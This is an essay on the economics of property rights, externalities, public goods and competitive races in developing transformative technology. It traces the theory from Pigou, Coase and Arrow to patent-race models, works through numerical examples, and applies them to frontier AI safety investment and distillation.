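# Private property rights, market competition and the development of transformative technology

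## Private returns, external effects and public goods

Market economies leave most technological development to firms that own what they make and compete to sell it. Ownership lets a firm recover what it spends on research, and competition gives it a reason to hurry, because a rival may take the returns first. Since the 1920s, economists have asked whether these two forces lead firms to develop the technologies that society values most, and at a speed that is good for society. The question matters most for transformative technologies, which could change the whole economy as much as electricity or industrialisation did, because the benefits that developers cannot collect and the harms that they do not pay for may both be very large. Recent work applies the question to frontier AI, which covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors.

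Much of the analysis compares the private return, which is what the developer of a technology gains from it, with the social return, which is what everyone together gains, net of every cost and harm. A firm goes ahead with a project when it expects a positive private return. Economists compare the firm with a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts all gains and losses and goes ahead when the social return is positive.

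### What it means to own a technology

In an encyclopedia entry at Econlib, the economist Armen Alchian defines a property right as the exclusive authority to decide how people use a resource. Private ownership adds the exclusive right to the resource's services, including the income from it, and the right to sell or rent it out at an agreed price. The owner of a data centre can therefore decide whether its computers train a new model or answer customers' questions. The owner can also exclude others, keep the fees, and sell the building to another firm.

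Alchian also gives the standard case for leaving such decisions to owners. An owner who puts a resource to one use gives up what others would have paid for the best alternative, so even a selfish owner has to consider what other people want. This incentive disappears where nobody keeps the gains. A Soviet collective farm manager who could have rushed wheat to Moscow before it rotted had no claim on the extra profit, and so was more likely to go home early. The argument holds only if everyone affected by the decision can bid, and people who breathe a factory's smoke usually cannot.

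A technology consists partly of equipment and partly of ideas, and the law protects ideas much less completely. Chips and buildings are ordinary property, with no expiry date. Alchian notes that because ideas and procedures cost almost nothing to copy, the law typically protects them only for a fixed term. A patent is a temporary right to stop others from selling an invention. Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams (2019), in *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation*, explain that the prospect of charging buyers a higher mark-up under a patent encourages research. Rivals can still often invent around the patent. Copyright covers expression, such as the text of a program, but Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that it does not cover ideas, systems or methods of operation. A trade secret is valuable information that a firm keeps to itself. The law forbids stealing it but allows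 others to work it out, and according to Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, reverse engineering a product on public sale is a standard lawful way to do so.

AI models fit none of these forms well, and distillation shows the difficulty. A developer who distills a model trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one, which may belong to a competitor. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, describes the gaps in United States law. Most model outputs have no human author and so no copyright. Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, patents seldom survive scrutiny, and contracts bind only their parties and cannot always be enforced even against them. The research institute LawAI objects to the word "theft" because the distiller never takes the source code or the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). The trade-secret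 question is still in dispute. Mondaq reports the argument against treating distillation as traditional reverse engineering, which is that reverse engineering takes apart a finished good, whereas distillation targets what the model has learned at a cost of billions of dollars.

A developer may keep control of its technology even where its legal claim is weak. *Economic Property Rights* distinguishes legal (de jure) rights from economic (de facto) rights, and treats the latter as central to explaining how people and organisations behave. On that view, a company owns its model to the extent that it can keep others away from it, so a good security team may be worth more to the company than a patent.

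### Rivalry and excludability

Whether ownership works depends on the thing owned. The Nobel Prize's *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), a background essay on the laureates Paul Romer and William Nordhaus, sorts goods by the two properties Romer used, rivalry and excludability. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, so a machine is rival because two factories cannot run it at once. A good is excludable if its owner can stop other people from using it, by law or by technical means such as encryption. A public good is neither rival nor excludable.

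| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | A chip | Fish in a sea that nobody owns |
| **Non-rival** | A secret model | An openly published method; a lower risk of catastrophe |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) starts from the fact that an AI developer can use its computing power to serve customers, build stronger models or make models safer, but a unit used for one of these is unavailable for the other two. Chips, like other machines, have a price and an owner with a reason to use them carefully. The fish in the table have no such owner, so in Alchian's example a fisherman who throws back the small ones only leaves them for someone else to catch.

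A secret model is different because copying it does not use it up. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models against theft, notes that a competitor who obtained the weights could run or adapt the model at negligible marginal cost, while the original developer would still have its own copy. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Private or Public*, class language models as non-rival but excludable, up to a congestion point past which additional users get in each other's way. Congestion arises because each answer takes computing time on chips that others then cannot use, although any number of people can share the weights. A developer can also choose to give up exclusion by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

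An openly published method, such as a better way of training models, is a public good like the Pythagorean theorem, because everyone can use it and no one can be charged for it. The tests that developers and regulators use to measure AI models are a less obvious example. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a good test becomes a public good in the strict sense once it is a public standard. The organisation that builds it pays for the expert time and the validation, while researchers, regulators and business customers share the benefit. The paper therefore predicts that too few such tests will be built, and that the shortage will worsen as models improve, because harder tests cost more to make and eventually stop being useful.

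A lower risk of catastrophe is also a public good, and it is harder to make excludable than a new method. An inventor can keep a method secret or patent it, but nobody can sell a smaller chance of disaster to subscribers and withhold it from their neighbours. A company that spends money to reduce the risk also protects its competitors and billions of other people, and collects almost nothing from them.

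Non-rival goods create a pricing problem even when their owners can exclude people. The blueprint for a new product is expensive to create but cheap to copy, so once it exists, society does best if everyone who values a copy at more than the cost of making it gets one. To recover what it spent on the blueprint, a firm has to charge more than that cost, which requires some monopoly power, and some people who would have benefited go without. Kenneth Arrow made this conflict central to his 1962 analysis of invention.

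### From the private return to the social return

An externality is a benefit or harm, such as the smoke from Alchian's factory, that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. The landowner could in principle own the air above the land too and charge for pollution, but air is expensive to monitor and such rights cost too much to establish, so governments write environmental laws instead. The Nobel Prize essay pairs Romer's work on ideas with Nordhaus's on climate because new ideas and carbon dioxide both spread across the world and affect people whom the originator never had to consider, though ideas usually help those people and carbon dioxide usually harms them.

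The developer of a new technology gains a different amount from it than society does. Customers gain whenever they value a product at more than its price. This gain is not strictly an externality, because customers are parties to the sale, but the developer still doesn't capture it. Imitators gain from knowledge spillovers, the benefit that others get from a developer's discoveries without paying for them. Business stealing has the opposite effect, because it is the part of the developer's gain that comes from rivals and adds nothing to society's total. Bloom and colleagues give the example of "me too" drugs, where a firm may spend billions on a medicine only slightly better than a rival's and capture nearly the whole market with little gain for patients. The same research programme can both produce spillovers and take business from rivals. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, in *Identifying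 Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, therefore measure separately how close firms are in technology, where they learn from each other, and how close they are in their product markets, where they take each other's customers.

AI's harms to outsiders include pollution and losses of privacy. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over AI systems and severe misuse, whose costs firms do not factor into decisions about release and scale. Insurance might put a price on such risks, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the AI company Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

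Put together, the items form an accounting identity:

**Social return = private return + gains to customers and imitators − business stealing − harm to outsiders**

Suppose a project costs 100 and earns 130, of which 40 is profit that rivals would otherwise have made. Customers and imitators gain 90 beyond what they pay, and outsiders bear an expected harm of 150.

| | With the harm | Without the harm |
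|---|---|---|
| Earnings | 130 | 130 |
| Cost | −100 | −100 |
| **Private return** | **30** | **30** |
| Gains to customers and imitators | +90 | +90 |
| Business stealing | −40 | −40 |
| Harm to outsiders | −150 | 0 |
| **Social return** | **−70** | **80** |

The firm makes 30 in both columns, so it builds the project in either case, even though society gains 80 in one and loses 70 in the other. An expected harm of 150 could be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss of 150,000. With a possible loss of that size, the project stops being worthwhile for society once the chance exceeds about one in 1,900. Experts could easily disagree about a probability that small, and the firm has no financial reason to find out who is right.

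The same figures illustrate appropriability, the share of a technology's value that its developer can keep. Before costs and harms, the project creates 180 of new value, and the firm keeps half of it, 90. The firm also earns 40 that is existing value transferred from others.

### How much, which and how soon

Small changes to the example can make the market develop too little or too much. If the project does no harm to rivals but costs 140, the firm would lose 10 and drops it, although society would have gained 40. If the cost is 100 and the harm remains, but nobody except the firm gains, as with a pure "me too" product, the firm still makes 30 and goes ahead. Its rivals lose 40, so society is 10 worse off. Economists feared this kind of excess when they began to model patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to succeed takes most of the reward.

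The market can also pick the wrong technology. Suppose the firm can spend 100 on either the original project, without its harm, or a second project that earns only 110 but brings others a gain of 200 and takes nothing from rivals. The firm prefers the original project because its profit is 30 rather than 10, but a social planner would prefer the second because its net social gain is 210 rather than 80. Both projects cost 100, so the size of a country's research budget could not reveal the error.

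If a year's delay gave researchers time to cut the expected harm from 150 to 50, society would go from losing 70 to gaining 30, minus the value lost because the benefits arrived later. The firm would gain nothing by waiting, and it might lose its 30 if a rival finished first.

A market can make these errors at the same time, spending too little on research overall and too much on the parts that win customers from competitors, while also reaching a dangerous result too early. A general research subsidy would help with the first error but might worsen the other two.

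Frontier AI raises all three problems: how much is invested in research, which technologies it goes to, and how soon they arrive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that AI safety research has large spillovers and upfront fixed costs, which usually lead markets to underinvest, and calls it essentially a public good. The chips that could be used for this research can also earn fees or build a stronger model. In an illustrative scenario in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives safety 5 percent of a developer's computing power, capability research 50 percent and customers 45 percent. Companies are under little obligation to choose otherwise. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in February that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. Gan also models developers who each gain from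 arriving earlier but bear only part of the danger that their speed adds. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this pressure is real. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself.

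## 1920–1969: Why markets were expected to produce too little invention

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, the Cambridge economist Pigou asked what happens when part of an investment's product goes to people other than the investor. A lamp outside a private house also lights the street, and a lighthouse guides ships that pay no toll. Other investments harm people who did not make them, as when a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's land, or when motorists wear out the public roads. Self-interested investors therefore put too little money into lamps and lighthouses, and too much into game preserves and motor cars.

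Pigou thought scientific research was the most important source of benefits that investors cannot collect, because useful discoveries grow out of it in unexpected ways. Similarly, inventors of better industrial processes often can neither patent them nor keep them secret, so competition soon passes their extra profit to the public as lower prices. Pigou thought patents did little to encourage invention, which he considered mostly spontaneous. He thought they mainly steered inventors towards things of general use.

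### Taxes, bounties and bargains

Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing activities that benefit them. His examples included special taxes on alcohol and the free advice the Canadian government gave to farmers. Economists now use the term "Pigouvian tax" for a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. Recent proposals to tax AI use the same reasoning.

A tax on harm alone can make a firm drop a project that would benefit society. The project described earlier earns its developer 30 and society 80 before any harm to outsiders. If the expected harm is 50, society still gains 30, but a tax of 50 turns the firm's profit into a loss of 20, and the firm drops the project. To prevent this, the government would also have to pay a bounty for the benefits that the firm cannot collect. To set both amounts correctly, officials need to know how large the benefits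 and harms are, but for a rare catastrophe they can only guess.

Pigou did not count it as a social cost when a new technology hurt older producers by lowering prices. Canal owners had opposed the early railways, and towns that owned gasworks tried to hold back electric lighting. Pigou called their reasoning a fallacy, because customers gain what the old producers lose. He added that protecting old equipment would slow invention, since people are more likely to improve a method they can watch in use. The argument applies only to losses that reach rivals through prices, because harms such as smoke or a higher risk of disaster give customers no matching gain.

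Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that economists in this tradition were too quick to conclude that a harm should be taxed. Stopping a confectioner's noisy machines for the sake of the doctor next door harms the confectioner, so Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He then used the example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land to ask whether neighbours could settle such a conflict themselves.

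Suppose the rancher has two animals and is thinking of adding a third, which would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the law makes the rancher liable, the third animal costs $3 in compensation. If it does not, the farmer will pay up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and the rancher gives up that payment by adding the animal. In both cases, the rancher adds it only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs, so the liability rule changes who pays whom but not the size of the herd.

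Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a compensation rule alone would not. Suppose the farmer makes $2 a year from a field where the cattle do $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he can offer to pay the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field unplanted, and both are better off.

Later economists turned this argument into the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) version, rational people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient result whoever holds the rights at the start. The stronger claim, that they'll reach the *same* result, needs further assumptions, roughly that the amount people offer doesn't depend on how rich or poor the initial rights make them.

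Coase's solution works in practice only if rights are clear enough for people to know who has to pay whom, there are few enough parties to negotiate, and bargaining costs less than the gain from a deal. Coase called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption, because someone has to find the other parties, tell them what is on offer, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When these costs are high, he wanted economists to compare what markets, firms and regulators actually achieve, and to consider doing nothing. He suspected that economists overrated regulation, but he thought regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke that affects many people.

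### A risk that everyone bears

A possible global catastrophe would affect far more people than factory smoke does. Suppose the harmful project earns its developer $30 billion and imposes an expected harm of $150 billion. Spread over eight billion people, the harm is about $19 each. The developer would give up the project for anything over $30 billion, or a little under $4 each, so a deal could leave everyone better off. But contacting one person and reaching an agreement with them could easily cost more than $4, and people who refuse to pay would be just as safe as those who pay.

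The law could instead give each person the right to refuse the risk. The developer would then need the consent of all eight billion people, and one refusal could block a project even if its risk were tiny and its benefits enormous. The initial rights therefore largely decide whether the project goes ahead, whereas with Coase's costless bargaining they would only decide who pays.

Paying one developer to abandon a dangerous technology might not make people much safer if other developers remain free to build it. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, described a similar problem, in which a farmer offers to pay an engineer to stop building a dam on land that anyone may use. The engineer can promise to stop, but cannot promise that another engineer won't finish the dam.

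People not yet born cannot bargain over how land is used, and Demsetz saw private ownership as a partial solution. An owner who exhausts the soil lowers the price that later buyers will pay, so the owner acts as a kind of broker between the present and the future. Land that everyone may use has no such broker, and its present users give too much weight to their own needs.

Nobody owns the world's future safety. Landowners and shareholders lose money if buyers start to expect a disaster, so they have some reason to object. But their losses reflect only the value of their property, which leaves out most of what future people would lose.

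### When people create property rights

Demsetz argued that property rights develop when the gain from making people take account of their effects on others exceeds the cost of doing so. New technologies and new markets can change either the gain or the cost, so property rights that are missing at one time may develop later.

His main evidence came from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock's research on the Montagnais people around Quebec. Accounts from the 1630s and 1640s, when families hunted mainly for food and their own clothing, contain no sign of private hunting land. Each hunter left less game for the others, but the effect was too small to be worth preventing. The fur trade made the animals much more valuable, and people hunted them much more. By the early eighteenth century, families were marking out territories, and an account from 1723 describes them cutting their crests into trees.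 A starving person could still eat an animal from someone else's beaver house, but had to leave the fur and the tail.

The peoples of the southwestern plains developed no comparable rights. The animals there had less commercial value and wandered over wide areas, so a boundary would have been harder to enforce and would have protected less. Forest animals stayed within small territories, which made ownership practical.

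Demsetz admitted that a rigorous test of the theory would need much more detailed evidence. His fur trade example shows a correlation in time and place, and it explains why people wanted new rights better than it explains how they agreed on them. He applied the same idea to patents and copyright. Lawmakers can create such rights for many inventions at a tolerable cost. A global risk is more like game on the plains, because no one can fence off a share of it, however valuable that would be.

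### Samuelson's condition for a public good

Where ownership cannot work, a government still has to decide how much of a good to provide. Paul Samuelson gave the condition for this decision in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces the idea of a public good to earlier writers, namely John Stuart Mill, Ugo Mazzola and Knut Wicksell. Samuelson's definition required only that a good be non-rival. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, credits Richard Musgrave with the usual textbook definition, which adds non-excludability.

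An extra loaf of bread feeds whoever gets it, so each buyer can compare its price with their own benefit. An extra unit of a public good benefits everyone at once, so the planner has to add up the benefits:

**MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC**

Each MB is one person's marginal benefit, the amount of other goods that person would give up for one more unit of the public good. MC is the marginal cost, the amount of other goods that society must give up to produce that unit. The lecture notes *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017) derive the condition for two people by making one as well off as possible without making the other worse off. If the two sides were unequal, changing the amount of the public good could make at least one person better off without making anyone else worse off.

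Suppose three farms share a flood wall, and the next metre costs 120. The farms value it at 60, 50 and 40. No farm would pay 120 alone, but the metre is worth 150 to them together, so they should build it. If they value the metre after that at 50, 40 and 30, their total of 120 just equals the cost, and the wall should go no further.

It is difficult to find out what people really think a public good is worth. If each farm pays in proportion to the value it states, the first farm can report 30 for the next metre instead of 60. The reported total is still high enough, at 120, for the farms to build it, and the first farm pays much less. But if all three farms halve their figures, the total falls to 75 and they don't build it. This is the free-rider problem. Economic Sociology's *Paul Samuelson* (2017) quotes the 1954 article: "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

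Samuelson's early critics complained that most of what governments provide does not fit his definition of a public good. Stephen Enke pointed out in 1955 that a road or a public library gets worse for each user as it becomes more crowded. Samuelson agreed that he had described an extreme case and that many real goods lie between the extremes. His theory was also of limited practical help to governments. Hammond observes that Samuelson showed why markets and voluntary contributions would fail to find the right amount of a public good, but did not offer a workable way to find it.

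### Research as a product

Richard Nelson applied similar reasoning to basic research in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Basic research aims to understand something without a particular product in view, and its economic value comes mainly from the later inventions it makes possible. Those inventions may appear in industries where the firm that paid for the research does no business. A firm with many product lines has a better chance of using an unexpected result, but it still collects only part of the value.

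In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, Nelson later judged that much of the argument had stood up well, but that he had been partly wrong about one major point, because people had patented some basic results. He still thought such results belonged in the public domain, and spent most of the essay on the problems these patents had caused. A patent on a basic result raises the private return to finding it, but can make later inventions harder to reach.

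Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) extended the case from basic research to invention in general. Invention produces information, and Arrow argued that uncertainty, indivisibility and inappropriability all stop competitive markets from producing the right amount of it.

No one can know in advance what research will find. In an ideal market, a firm could insure itself against every possible outcome and would then choose projects by their expected return. Real insurers cannot easily tell bad luck from bad decisions, so insurance against failed research would weaken researchers' incentive to succeed, just as insuring a house for more than it is worth gives the owner a reason to burn it down. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many small projects. Shareholders can also spread their money over many firms, but the managers who make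 the decisions then no longer receive the full reward. Arrow therefore expected firms to avoid some risky research that was worth doing.

Indivisibility means that a firm needs to acquire a piece of information only once, however much it produces. Supplying the information to another user costs almost nothing, so it has the same pricing problem as other non-rival goods. Arrow concluded that the more successfully an inventor charges for a discovery, the more it will be underused.

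Inappropriability is the difficulty of charging for a discovery. Using a discovery tends to reveal it, and employees take what they know to other firms. Arrow's example was a test showing that a certain metal resists heat. To collect the full value, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who used the metal for that reason and any researcher whom the result prompted to test related metals, and no patent office could keep track of all those users.

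Selling information also involves a paradox, because a buyer cannot know what it is worth before seeing it but has no need to pay afterwards. If a chemist offers a factory owner a cheaper way to make dye, the owner will ask how it works, and a full answer gives away what the chemist is selling. An enforceable patent solves the problem, because the chemist can explain the method and still forbid its use. Without one, buyers may offer only what similar information has been worth on average, so a seller with an unusually good idea gets too little for it.

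These problems are worst for basic research, which is mainly an input to other research. Early in a field, no one knows which approach will work, so it helps to try many and share the results. A firm that wants to profit from its results has to restrict that sharing.

### The gain from a cheaper process

Arrow also asked whether a monopoly has more reason to invent than a competitive industry. To isolate this question, he assumed that an inventor can collect royalties without difficulty and that only the monopoly itself can invent for a monopolised market. Suppose demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the quantity sold, and an invention lowers the cost of each unit from 60 to 50.

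Before the invention, the monopolist does best by selling 20 units at 80, for a profit of 20 × 20 = 400 per period. Afterwards it sells 25 units at 75, and its profit rises to 25 × 25 = 625. The invention is therefore worth 225 per period to the monopolist.

In a competitive industry, the price starts at 60, equal to the cost of production, and customers buy 40 units. An outside inventor can charge a royalty of 10 per unit, because producers would keep the old method if the royalty were higher. The price stays at 60 and the inventor earns 400. If the new method were free to use, the price would fall to 50. Customers would save 400 on the 40 units they already bought and gain another 50 from buying ten more, so society would gain 450.

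The second column of figures repeats the calculation for a much larger invention, which lowers the cost to 10. The inventor now earns the most by setting a royalty that brings the price down to 55, because the extra sales bring in more than a higher price would.

| Gain per period | Cost falls from 60 to 50 | Cost falls from 60 to 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Monopolist | 225 | 1,625 |
| Inventor licensing to a competitive industry | 400 | 2,025 |
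| Society, with the inventor's royalty | 400 | 2,237.5 |
| Society, with the product sold at its new cost | 450 | 3,250 |

The monopolist has less incentive to invent because it already earns 400 and gains only what the invention adds to that, while the outside inventor starts from nothing. Both gain less than society could. The outside inventor captures 89 percent of the possible gain from the small invention, but only 62 percent from the large one. Arrow tentatively suggested that markets might be biased against major inventions, which would matter a great deal for transformative technologies. But a large invention can still earn far more in total, as it does here, so the bias would affect whether it is developed only when its research costs are also high.

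Arrow assumed that newcomers could not threaten the monopolist. He treated a firm that rivals could displace with their own inventions as closer to the competitive case, because its existing profit is not secure.

### How long a patent should last

The inventor in Arrow's model collects royalties indefinitely, but real patents expire. In *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969), William Nordhaus worked out how to choose their length. A longer patent raises the reward for research, so firms do more of it and lower their costs further, but customers wait longer for the price to fall. The best length is reached when the value of the extra research no longer exceeds the loss from the extra waiting.

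The small invention above illustrates the trade-off if each period is a year and the invention stays useful forever. While the patent lasts, the inventor earns 400 a year and society loses the 50 a year it would gain at the lower price. At an interest rate of 5 percent, ten years of royalties are worth about 3,090 today and twenty years about 4,980. A ten-year patent is therefore enough to pay for an invention that costs 3,000 to develop, but not an equally useful one that costs 4,900.

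Extending the patent to twenty years brings society the expensive invention, for a net gain of about 3,480. But the law gives both inventions the same term, so customers also wait ten more years for the full benefit of the cheap one and lose about 240. The extension is clearly worthwhile if there is one invention of each kind, but it does slightly more harm than good if there are fifteen cheap inventions for every expensive one.

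Waiting for a patent to expire costs more when the invention is larger. If the cost per unit falls by 20 instead of 10, the royalties double to 800 a year, but the yearly loss quadruples to 200. The case for a long patent is therefore weaker when researchers can make large improvements cheaply. Even the best patent length leaves a loss, because the same expiry date affects both how much people invent and how widely others can use their inventions.

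### A real market and a real government

Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require a government, or some other body not governed by profit and loss, to finance research. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Demsetz objected to Arrow's reasoning. He wrote that economists presented the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement" (quoted in Farmer Hayek's blog post *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). Demsetz called this the nirvana approach and wanted economists to compare institutions that could actually exist instead. Most economists now call the approach the nirvana fallacy (Essential Scholars, 2023).

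The earlier project, which would lose its developer 10 but gain society 40, would be built with a subsidy of just over 10. But officials might be unable to tell it apart from projects on which society loses 25. If they fund two of those as well, the programme leaves society 10 worse off than if the government had done nothing, even though a worthwhile project would have gone unbuilt without a subsidy.

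Demsetz also disputed Arrow's comparison of monopoly and competition. Arrow's monopolist starts with half the output of the competitive industry, so it saves money on fewer units. If demand in the competitive industry were lower, at P = 100 − 2Q, it too would start with 20 units, and the inventor could collect only 200 in royalties, less than the monopolist's gain of 225. Arrow's ranking is still correct for a given market, where a monopoly produces less. Demsetz's version separates the effect of lower output from the incentive to invent.

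Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz* is a little unfair to Arrow when it says he simply assumed that government intervention would bring the economy closer to the best outcome. Arrow admitted that officials would struggle to decide how much to spend and how to prevent waste, and he cited the economist Charles Hitch's view that governments avoid risky research and centralise too much.

Hitch's comment on Arrow's paper gives an example of a government buying research. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built prototypes with their own money, and the United States Army Air Corps tested them and gave the winner a production contract. By the early 1960s, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, so the Air Force chose a developer from drawings and paid its costs plus a fee. Companies had good reason to promise too much, and once the Air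 Force had picked a winner, no competitor was left to pressure it to keep its promises. Hitch thought the resulting waste was serious, but he did not propose leaving such work to the market, since no company could bear the risk alone.

Demsetz's objection does not settle how much markets underinvest in research or how well governments correct this, and economists have tried to measure the returns to research ever since. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) acknowledged serious theoretical objections to public support for research, but found that the evidence still favoured the older presumption that markets alone would invest too little.

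## 1968–1992: How competition can produce too much research too early

Pigou, Nelson and Arrow had explained that firms might invent too little because they could not keep the whole benefit of their inventions. In *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968), the economist Yoram Barzel assumed instead that they could, and that anyone could try to invent something but only the first to succeed would own it. He concluded that firms would then invent too early, and could use up the invention's entire value by hurrying. Over the next 25 years, economists found several other ways in which competition could lead to too much research.

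### When to invent

Suppose an invention costs 100 whenever someone makes it, and yields a yearly benefit from then on. The possible benefit grows by 3 percent a year because demand grows, even before anyone makes the invention. The interest rate is 5 percent.

Delaying the invention by a year loses that year's benefit, but the 100 it would cost can earn 5 in interest. A social planner would therefore wait until the benefit reaches 5 a year, or rI, where r is the interest rate and I is the cost of the invention.

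Firms in a race cannot wait that long. If the yearly benefit starts at b and grows at a rate g, all the future benefits together are worth b/(r − g) today. An invention that starts by yielding 2 a year is therefore already worth 2/0.02, or 100, which is what it costs. A firm that waits any longer leaves a profit for a rival who goes first, so the two dates are:

**Social planner: invent when the yearly benefit reaches rI = 5**

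**Racing firms: invent when the yearly benefit reaches (r − g)I = 2**

At 3 percent growth, the annual benefit takes about 30 years to rise from 2 to 5, so the race produces the invention about 30 years too early. If everyone had waited, society would have paid 100 for something worth 250. Discounted to the date when the racing firms invent, that gain of 150 is worth about 33, and the race eliminates all of it. Faster growth makes the invention even more premature. At 4 percent, firms invent when the benefit is only 1 a year, about 40 years too early.

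Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* applies Barzel's argument to land. A farmer's labour and equipment produce 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West they would produce less at first, but 10 more with each year that passes. The best time to move is when the plot's output would reach 200. But if the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, one farmer will move a year early to be sure of getting it, another will move two years early to beat the first, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 percent, someone moves ten years early, and the losses of those ten years cancel all the later gains. Haddock contrasts this with a new firm entering a monopolised market, where customers gain more than the old firm loses. No one gains from the early farmer's losses, because the labour and equipment produce less than they would have in the East.

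Barzel admitted that his assumption of full ownership was "quite strong". As Abramowicz, in *Patent Auctions*, explains, firms may invent too early or too late if others receive part of the benefit. In the example, a smaller share for the inventor delays the race:

| Share of the benefit the inventor keeps | Yearly benefit when racing firms invent | Timing |
|---:|---:|---|
| 100% | 2 | About 30 years too early |
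| 60% | 3.3 | About 14 years too early |
| 40% | 5 | On time |
| 25% | 8 | About 16 years too late |

The spillovers that worried Arrow can therefore be useful, because they reduce the prize and give inventors less reason to rush. A patent that expires has the same effect. In the example, a patent of about 25 years would give the inventor 40 percent of the total value, which would lead them to invent at the right time. If the benefit grew at only 1 percent a year, the right term would be about 40 years. For this reason, Haddock doubts that a single patent term can suit every invention, but he is sure that an endless one would be worse.

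For land and minerals, he prefers auctions, which the United States has used for minerals on its continental shelf. Bidders compete away the expected profit by paying the government instead of by starting early, and the winner can then wait for the best time to start. But an auction works only if the seller can describe what is for sale, so no one in the eighteenth century could have auctioned the radio spectrum.

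### Information that moves wealth from one person to another

A firm may also do too much research because knowing something before others do is profitable in itself. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, Hirshleifer (1971) first considered information that everyone will eventually have, such as next year's weather.

In his example, everyone owns the same claims to next year's corn, 200 units in a good year and 80 in a bad one, and people can trade these claims in advance. A person who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell their bad-year claims, which will turn out to be worthless, and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. The harvest is no larger, so the extra corn comes from other people. If everyone learned this at once, prices would adjust and each person would still end up with 200 units. The community should therefore pay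 nothing for the forecast, even though any one member would pay a lot to learn it secretly.

A forecast can help society if it changes what people produce, but it may not do so while it is private. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can invest one unit of corn to grow either 25 more units for a good year or 24 more for a bad one. At market prices, the bad-year corn sells for more in advance. Someone who secretly knows that the year will be good will therefore still invest for the bad one and sell the corn before anyone else finds out. But after speculating, this person has a reason to publish the forecast so that prices move, and other people can then invest for the good year.

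People who disagree may together spend more on information than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about breeding. An owner who expects to win $90 in bets would not pay for the race alone, but several owners, each convinced of having the fastest horse, would gladly share the cost.

Hirshleifer then extended the argument to discoveries that nature would not reveal by itself. Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, largely without success. But he was also the first to know that the price of cotton was likely to fall and that land suitable for growing it would become more valuable, and he could have speculated on both. Pigou had not counted such price changes as a social cost, because one person gains what another loses. Hirshleifer argued that the first person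 to know can choose to be on the winning side, and that the expected profit can motivate research that costs more than it is worth to society.

This weakens the case for patents, since inventors may have another source of profit. But Hirshleifer did not conclude that patents were unnecessary, because speculative profits might be much larger or much smaller than an invention's value. An inventor with little money cannot speculate on a large scale, buyers may not believe someone who offers to sell a secret, and cotton prices also move for reasons unrelated to gins.

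### Many firms and one prize

Barzel's firms know exactly what they have to spend to succeed, whereas firms in a patent race spend money on a chance of success. In the simplest version, each firm pays 10 for an equal chance at a prize of 100. One firm alone would make 90. A second firm would have an even chance of winning and expect to make 40, so it enters. Society still gets only one invention, but now pays 20 for it. Firms keep entering until there are ten, which together spend 100, the whole value of the prize, and on average make no profit.

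Some duplication is worthwhile if a project can fail. Suppose each firm has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and successful firms have an equal chance at the prize. The second firm then raises the chance of getting the invention from 50 to 75 percent, which is worth 25 to society for a cost of 10. The third firm is also worth its cost but the fourth isn't, so a social planner would stop at three. In a race, nine firms would enter.

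Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) added time to the race. Each firm chooses how much to invest, and a larger investment gives it a higher success rate, which is its chance of making the discovery in a given year. The first firm to succeed gets the prize. If n firms each have a success rate h, the interest rate is r and the prize is worth V when someone wins it, the race is worth the following amounts before the cost of research:

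**Value to one firm = Vh/(r + nh)**

**Value to society = Vnh/(r + nh)**

Suppose five firms compete for a prize of 1,000, each with a success rate of 10 percent a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. The race is worth 182 to each firm. If one firm raises its rate to 11 percent, it gains 14.6, but its four rivals together lose 13.0 because they are less likely to win. Society gains only the difference, 1.6, from getting the invention slightly sooner. If the extra speed costs 10, every firm will buy it, whatever the others do. Together they spend 50 to produce a gain to society of less than 8.

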